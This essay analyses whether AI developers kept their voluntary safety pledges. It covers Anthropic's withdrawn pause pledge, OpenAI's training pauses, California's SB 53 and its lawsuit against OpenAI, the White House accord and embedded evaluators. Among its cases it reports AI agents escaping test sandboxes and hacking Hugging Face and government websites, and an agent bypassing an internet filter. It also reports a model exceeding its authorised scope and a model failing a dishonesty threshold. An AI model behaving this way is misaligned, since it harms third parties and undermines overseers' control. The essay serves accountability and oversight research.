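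Kaplan's argument has a similar gap. If pausing alone is useless, the obvious replacement is a promise to pause if the other leading developers do too. The new policy has an appendix of commitments about competitors, but Karnofsky doesn't see the race as this kind of coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that any leading developer would slow down much because of a policy like this, and would rather companies admitted it.

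### Whether an open revision is a breach

Openly withdrawing a standing commitment is not by itself a breach. Karnofsky points out that earlier versions of the policy included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Gallagher doesn't mention this warning, which makes the change look more like a broken promise than it was. Anthropic also published its reasons, unlike the companies that dropped their climate targets without explanation.

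A change also counts as a revision only if it was made before a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, but also that models had clearly come close to some thresholds and that it was often unsure whether they had passed them. Anthropic made that judgement itself, under the pressure that Karnofsky describes. Unless someone shows that a model had already crossed one of the thresholds, the entry should be "revised, weaker", with a note that nobody independent checked whether one had.

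People who relied on the old promise may still have a grievance. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how much the company benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned.

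Suppose the firm with the testing promise wins a retailer's business by advertising that it always waits for the laboratory's results, though the small print lets it change that policy. If it later does so, it hasn't broken the agreement, but the retailer has lost something it thought it was getting. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its pledge, or officials who thought a law less urgent because of it, would be in the same position.

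The revision is harder to judge against the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also signed. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company couldn't control is in one of that text's numbered paragraphs, and the text allows companies' approaches "as detailed in" those paragraphs to evolve. Read literally, this lets a company revise even its promise to stop, if it gives reasons. On a narrower reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below the thresholds but must still keep them there. The narrower reading fits the agreement's purpose better, because the literal one would let a company drop almost any commitment. Since both readings are possible, a scorer should record the result under each.

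The dispute over the word "breach" matters less for predicting what Anthropic will do. The company kept its policy when following it was moderately burdensome, and changed it when following it was expected to require a pause of perhaps years. Anyone counting on that pause would have been disappointed either way, though they learned this sooner from an announcement than they would have from a breach.

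### Companies that stopped their own work

Later that year, two of the same companies gave something up for safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

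A pledge, an incident or outside pressure could explain such a pause, and each would produce a different pattern. If a pledge caused it, the pause should start when a model reaches the stated threshold and end when the company meets the stated standard. If an incident caused it, the pause should cover the systems that failed and end once the company has fixed them. If outside pressure caused it, the pause should start when critics or investigators appear and end when they lose interest.

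One part of OpenAI's restraint fits its pledge well. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework required it to halt development of a critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. If that rule still applied, this is the closest any of these episodes comes to a company stopping because its own framework required it. But the attack on Hugging Face had come to light less than a month earlier, and OpenAI would have had good reason to tighten its controls even without a framework.

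The September pause looks more like a response to incidents. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

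On either account something had gone wrong first, but on the second, outside pressure could have played a larger part. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating several AI developers. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed with a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, and both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Carrying on as usual a week later would have embarrassed OpenAI. The company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

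On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's summary of the report, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, because it gave up a finished or nearly finished product while its competitors were still releasing theirs. The decision is also quite easy to explain without a pledge, since businesses would hesitate to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have cost OpenAI more than the delay.

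Anthropic's case helps to separate the explanations, because the company had dropped its pause pledge six months earlier. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. These measures are much more likely to have been a response to the incidents than to the old pledge.

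Anthropic held back without a binding promise to do so, which gives Karnofsky's view some support. But suspending some training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development for years. OpenAI's pauses don't refute his prediction, because he doubted only that companies would slow down significantly *because of* a safety policy, and OpenAI may have paused mainly because of the incidents. If developers with similar frameworks but no such incidents kept training as before, that would suggest the incidents mattered more than the frameworks.

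The table gives the most defensible entry for each episode. Where a company held back, the last column gives the likeliest reason.

| Episode | Promise in force | What the company did | Entry or likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Had published none by June 2026 | Broken |
| xAI's framework | The same | Published a draft for future models only, and the full version in August 2025 | Partly kept |
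| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dishonesty below 50% before deployment | Released the model at 71.9% | Broken, unless the exception for benefits applies |
| Google's Deep Think update | New evaluations after a material improvement | Released the update and said it had evaluated it | Unresolved |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Activate them for models above a threshold | Activated them before it was sure they were needed | Kept |
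| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Withdrew the pledge and published its reasons | Revised, weaker |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Halt development at the critical level, if the 2025 rule still applied | Paused some work on Astra and some training | An incident, perhaps with help from the pledge |
| OpenAI's September pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its safety framework | Stopped work involving tools and gave up an October release | Incidents and test results, perhaps with outside pressure |
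| Anthropic's paused training environments | No pledge to pause development | Suspended the riskier ones for several weeks | An incident |

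## When a voluntary AI pledge becomes enforceable in law

In August 2025, xAI released a model that missed the company's own honesty threshold. Critics could publicise the breach, but no American law specifically required a developer to follow its safety framework. California has had such a law since January 2026. States can also use older laws against misleading business practices, which apply to anything a company tells the public, including how carefully it tests its models.

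### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California's legislature first tried to regulate the most powerful AI models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Shortly before he signed it, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on making developers disclose what they do.

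As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains, most of the duties fall on large developers, which under the law means those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

1. publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
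2. follow that framework;
3. publish any important change to it, with reasons, within 30 days;
4. publish a report when it releases a new frontier model;
5. make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or about whether it is following its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith;
6. tell the state about "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days.

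Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws make a developer keep its promises but let it decide most of what it promises. If xAI released the same model today, California might seek a penalty, but xAI could avoid one by raising its dishonesty limit first. A developer can still get out of a promise, as long as it does so publicly. Read literally, the 30-day rule might even let it change a promise, release a model under the new promise and tell the public a few weeks later.

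The penalty is also small compared with what a company might gain from an early release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model two weeks early is worth $20 million and carries a 25% chance that the state will sue and win $1 million. The expected penalty is only $250,000. If the law deters that company, it will probably be because a lawsuit could damage its reputation or bring its internal documents into court.

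### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models to stop them from, for example, deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

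OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

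| Reading of the framework | What OpenAI had to do | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the safeguards | Put them in place before release | Broken, if they were missing |
| Only a High-rated model with long-range autonomy needs them | Put them in place if the model had that autonomy | Kept, if OpenAI was right that it did not |

Even the second reading leaves some doubt. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model had a 50% chance of having this autonomy before testing, and that the tests would detect it 70% of the time with no false alarms. After the model passed, there would still be a 23% chance that it had the autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already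 topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. So it matters whether the framework requires the safeguards unless OpenAI can rule out autonomy, or only once OpenAI has found it.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its clarification with the model, when it already knew which reading would allow the release without the extra safeguards. A clarification published months earlier would have been more convincing. This one came too late to count as a revision, so a scorer should judge the release by the framework's original text, which may still support OpenAI's reading.

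Under SB 53, nobody has the job of settling such a question before a release. The developer interprets its own framework first, and a court can correct it only if the attorney general sues. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a ruling on OpenAI's obligations, like the International Court of Justice's ruling on Nigeria's obligations in Bakassi, both sides can keep claiming that the text supports them.

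Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have more reason to write them clearly, but whether courts would do so is an open question. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought violating the law would be especially embarrassing because it requires so little. By his account, a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it rather than violate it.

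### Public assurances as claims that can be false

A firm that tells customers it tests every product is making a factual claim. If it skips some tests, the claim is false, even if no law required the tests. American laws against deceptive business practices can therefore apply to some voluntary pledges without an AI-specific law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this approach against Facebook in 2011, when it accused the company of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted an order on how it handled personal information, which made its own assurances legally binding. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

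This approach works best against specific claims about what a company is already doing. "We monitor every test" is false if the company runs even one test without monitoring. "We will pause if our models become too dangerous" is harder to challenge, because a company may mean it at the time and later change its mind. "We take safety seriously" is so vague that it is hard to prove false.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove only that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A court can therefore decide such a case without knowing whether the directors were sincere. This is useful because researchers have learned little about negotiators' motives.

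The FTC is investigating several AI developers. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes the investigation as industry-wide, says it followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and notes that such investigations can take years. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted it. Fifteen states besides California have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

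The Florida Attorney General's Office has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. That case concerns people who used the product, but escaped AI agents might attack businesses that were never OpenAI's customers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in a San Francisco court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a civil code section on *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community or many people.

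Neither the caption nor the summary of the two claims in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cites SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" practices.

The older laws may suit the facts better. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the reporting rule excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI still had to follow its published framework. But a case about the framework could become another argument over its wording, while the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public.

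| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
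| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections from models during testing and broke its own internal policies |

These are allegations. When IBTimes UK reported on the case that month, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and neither side had announced a settlement.

The first row looks like the state's strongest point, if OpenAI's statements were as definite as the state describes them. Learning about an attack from the victim is hard to reconcile with "constant oversight", although a company can watch its tests closely and still miss something. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 in the second row comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Eighty failures in 100,000 tests would suggest a much safer laboratory than 80 in 1,000, but either would contradict a promise that no model could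 get out.

The third row is harder to assess. KQED reports that OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. This could be a reasonable way to run a test, and it doesn't contradict a promise to contain the models, but it made the public's safety depend more heavily on the containment.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the Hugging Face attack and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The safeguards include more isolated test environments and more monitoring (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging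 Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI can't show that it described its own tests accurately by pointing to other developers with the same problem or to improvements made afterwards. A better defence might be that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. The state uses those warnings to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, but OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it never hid the danger. Much will depend on what it said about its own laboratory, since a company can warn about a danger in general while giving false reassurance about its own work.

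The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. Pusateri told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The state replied by pointing to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website for health statistics.

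California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. Courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as one violation, which can greatly change the total. For example, if a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 altogether. If it instead counted each of one million people who read a misleading statement, again once against each defendant, they would owe $5 billion.

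The evidence from the case may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that the state's right to demand documents could produce a fuller account of what happened. Those documents might show whether OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the test environment and whether managers overruled them, which outsiders seldom learn about any company. But much of this could stay private if the two sides settle before trial.

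### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less. The public could still be better off. Suppose a developer voluntarily promises ten safeguards but uses only five, three of which it would have used anyway, so its promises add two safeguards. Once the law makes its promises enforceable, it promises six safeguards and uses them all, including those three, so its promises now add three.

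If a company promised only three safeguards that it would have used anyway, it would have a perfect record of compliance, but its promises would add nothing. Downs and colleagues described shallow promises of this kind in treaties. The content of the promises therefore matters more than their number.

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Anthropic kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which Anthropic says sets out what it thinks good practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

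This could be explained by fear of being sued over Anthropic's more ambitious promises. Anthropic's own explanation fits too, since a company that wants to try out new safety rules has good reason to keep them apart from those it must follow by law. If firm numbers and deadlines kept disappearing from successive versions of the compliance framework while similar promises remained in the voluntary policy, fear of lawsuits would be the likelier reason.

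The biggest change so far came in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Fear of lawsuits doesn't readily explain the change, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and Holden Karnofsky's reasons for dropping it were mainly about competitors and the difficulty of the safeguards. Companies can evidently weaken a promise without much threat of enforcement. The law's contribution is hard to estimate because SB 53 covers all the leading American developers, which leaves few similar companies for comparison.

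SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the statute, but not with a separate voluntary policy. If Anthropic told the public that it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, though, a state could still argue that the statement was deceptive.

The law on deception gives companies a reason to be vague, since "we use appropriate safeguards" is harder to disprove than "we test every model for two weeks". SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds and protects its model weights, but a company can still write about them vaguely.

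In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant American federal agency. This would spare companies from satisfying several overlapping sets of rules. But if signing were enough, California would give credit for a promise without checking whether the company kept it, and the effect would depend on how strictly others enforced the code or agreement.

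Enforcement could also discourage companies from admitting failures. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed models escaping from their test environments, according to KQED, which noted that the others' silence didn't mean they had had no such incidents. If states sue mainly over incidents that companies reveal, developers can reduce their legal risk by staying silent. In September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain, Reuters reports, and the lawsuit two months later may make other companies hesitate to promise the same. Requiring every developer to report escapes during testing would remove much of the advantage of silence, provided that the penalty for hiding an escape was greater than the likely consequences of admitting it.

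## Testing the 2026 White House accord and the promise of embedded evaluators

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was hard to settle partly because OpenAI and its critics began arguing about what the promise meant only after the model was out. Outsiders can avoid some of this by deciding how they will judge a pledge before it falls due. That takes five steps:

1. Copy the exact text.
2. List what is due, and when.
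3. Find out what the party was already doing.
4. Name the coming occasions on which keeping the pledge would cost it something.
5. Write down what each outcome would show.

Two pledges from September 2026 suit this procedure because much of what the companies promised was still to come in early December. In one, made at the White House, six companies accepted a set of safety controls. In the other, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

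### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, executives of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (previously xAI) signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems;
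- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. A company can therefore drop its commitments whenever it likes. It might still hesitate to annoy the officials in charge, since Andrew Ferguson, one leader of the administration's AI task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. But that pressure would come more from the commission's investigation of AI developers than from the accord.

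Copying the accord's text also guards against reading too much into it. Sanger (2026) says the companies committed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The accord's four layers require an outside auditor or evaluator, but not one who works inside the company. They also don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could keep a bad report private without breaking the accord.

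### What falls due, and when

The companies agreed to the first deadlines at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. CNA reports the White House's account of those deadlines.

| What is due | Date | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Who is on it, and whether it existed before |
| An external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, task and terms |
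| An announced process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves |
| A meeting of the board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | A dated statement from the committee |

The wording is firmer on standards than on committee meetings. The companies "committed" to having standards in place, but each said only that it "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed to hold the meeting could say it had kept its word. A company could also meet the deadline for standards by adopting very low ones.

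The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If common standards never appear, fear of such lawsuits would be a plausible reason, as it was when American banks came under attack for their climate alliance.

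### What the companies were already doing

Meeting these deadlines will show little if the companies already had most of the required bodies when they signed. Sanger writes that many of the executives at the signing were already taking the steps in the accord, which closely resembles the 2023 commitments to the White House. Crowell & Moring's review notes that many developers have internal safety teams.

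The evidence is fullest for OpenAI. The company says it has given outsiders early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that had tested its o3 model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that included pre-release versions. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which could probably serve as the committee in the fourth layer.

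Some developers had gone further by sharing their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although they decided what METR could disclose.

Appointing an outside auditor by the same deadline would be a real change for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, or SpaceXAI if the company had never had one. A scorer should therefore record what each of the six had in place on 28 September, the day before the signing. The accord could still have helped by stopping a company from dropping existing controls, but the appointment of an auditor would not show that.

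### Occasions when the accord would be costly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is as likely to honour the accord as merely to invoke it. A company that honours it would appoint an auditor on time 98% of the time. One that only invokes it would do so 90% of the time, because it already works with suitable people and wants the publicity. By the same reasoning as for reliable and opportunistic firms, meeting the deadline raises the observer's probability that the company honours the accord from 50% to only 52%, while missing it lowers that probability to 17%.

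A short delay in finding auditors may deserve more patience, since six large companies may be looking for them in the same month. KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world do safety evaluations.

Whether a company publishes an unfavourable audit would be a much better test. If 40% of companies that honour the accord would publish a damaging report in full, but only 4% of the others would, publication raises the probability that a company honours the accord from 50% to 91%. Keeping the report private lowers it only to 38%, since most companies that honour the accord would do the same. Because publication would be voluntary, it would be better evidence of the company's disposition than of its compliance.

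The companies have a lot to lose by publishing such a report. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Sanger reports that many on Wall Street expect a valuation above $2 trillion. California could use a damaging audit of OpenAI in its lawsuit. Publishing only a favourable summary would avoid these risks, so a summary should count for little unless the auditor confirms that it omits nothing important.

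The board committee would face its hardest decision if an auditor found a fault just before an important launch. Stopping the release against the managers' wishes would be strong evidence that the fourth layer works, but approving a cancellation they had already decided on would be almost no evidence. OpenAI cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the accord existed, so the company can evidently stop a launch without it. To credit the accord with a later cancellation, an observer would need a launch plan or a committee statement showing that the managers wanted to go ahead.

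### Two promises of employee-like access

The other pledge dates from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, these evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, assess its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to giving this access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

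Neither promise had a deadline, so a scorer has to choose a reasonable one in advance. June 30, 2027 would leave time for the first pilots to finish and for the companies to learn from them. "Employee-like" also needs a definition. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR offered a useful one in October: access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That limit is reasonable because few employees can see everything in a company.

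In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and monitoring records | Only agreed questions, models and periods; only staff OpenAI has authorised |
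| Goodfire | Training runs and faults in models | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during the run, and records of how the models behaved | One run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI decides whether to grant further access |

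METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. This assessment looks closest to the audit of controls that the White House accord requires.

Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee is unlikely to speak freely under these rules.

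Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. Apollo may explain how a removal or a refusal to confirm something limits its conclusions, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rules. OpenAI approved Transluce's staff in advance and may ask Transluce to remove private information, but Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

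Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so the public may have to rely on the committee to act on the most important ones.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

The agreements give outsiders much more time than they had before. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. Apollo's six evaluators will have roughly 500 working days between them if they all work full time.

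The evaluators got more time, but apparently not the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could use Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had fired him, which may colour his view, but he knew how earlier evaluations had worked.

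Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. This admission is especially credible because an evaluator has reason to stay on good terms with the company it works in.

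OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but Altman himself set a standard when he promised evaluators the access an employee would have.

Security is a better defence for not letting evaluators read every message, because someone who wanted to steal a model would find Slack useful. But OpenAI could limit that risk by having evaluators work on its own computers and search only the relevant channels.

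As of early December, the fairest entry is "partly kept", with the promise of employee-like access still outstanding. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders in, and Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up assessment in early 2027. If the terms haven't improved by the end of June, the access promise would be better recorded as "broken".

OpenAI's reasons are hard to separate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced it to act, whereas Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing it. The sentence ITPro quotes supports neither reading very well, because OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also supported its commitments under the accord. Transluce announced its pilot three days before California sued, so the lawsuit itself probably didn't prompt the programme, but OpenAI already knew the state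 was investigating.

### Anthropic's own evaluators

Anthropic took a first step on 18 September, six days after its pledge. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. It described embedded evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's, including direct conversations with staff, but said many details were still unsettled.

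Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and in December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On the day of the September announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard because of the training partnership.

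Anthropic said that money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it was talking to METR about taking part using METR's own funding. That would remove the commercial conflict but not every tie, because METR has disclosed that some staff involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also planned to announce other evaluators within weeks.

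Anthropic's description in September was closer to the original pledge than OpenAI's terms in November. But comparing them directly would unfairly favour Anthropic, because Anthropic described a plan and OpenAI's terms are detailed agreements. Based on the September announcement alone, Anthropic's entry is "evaluator appointed, employee-like access not yet shown". To score both companies by the same standard, an observer would need to know whom Accenture can interview, what it can publish and whether Anthropic has refused it anything.

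Access is also only part of the test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. The most informative evidence about either company would be its response to a serious finding about a model it wanted to release soon.

### What later events would show

| Future observation | What it would favour | What else could explain it |
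|---|---|---|
| A company that already used outside evaluators names an auditor on time | Almost nothing about whether it honours the accord | It would have used one anyway |
| A company misses a deadline by months and doesn't explain why | It only invokes the accord | It couldn't find a qualified auditor |
| A company publishes an unfavourable audit in full | It accepts outside scrutiny even when this is costly | It expected a court or a leak to reveal the findings |
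| A board committee stops a release that managers wanted | The accord's fourth layer restrains the company | The committee feared lawsuits or lost customers |
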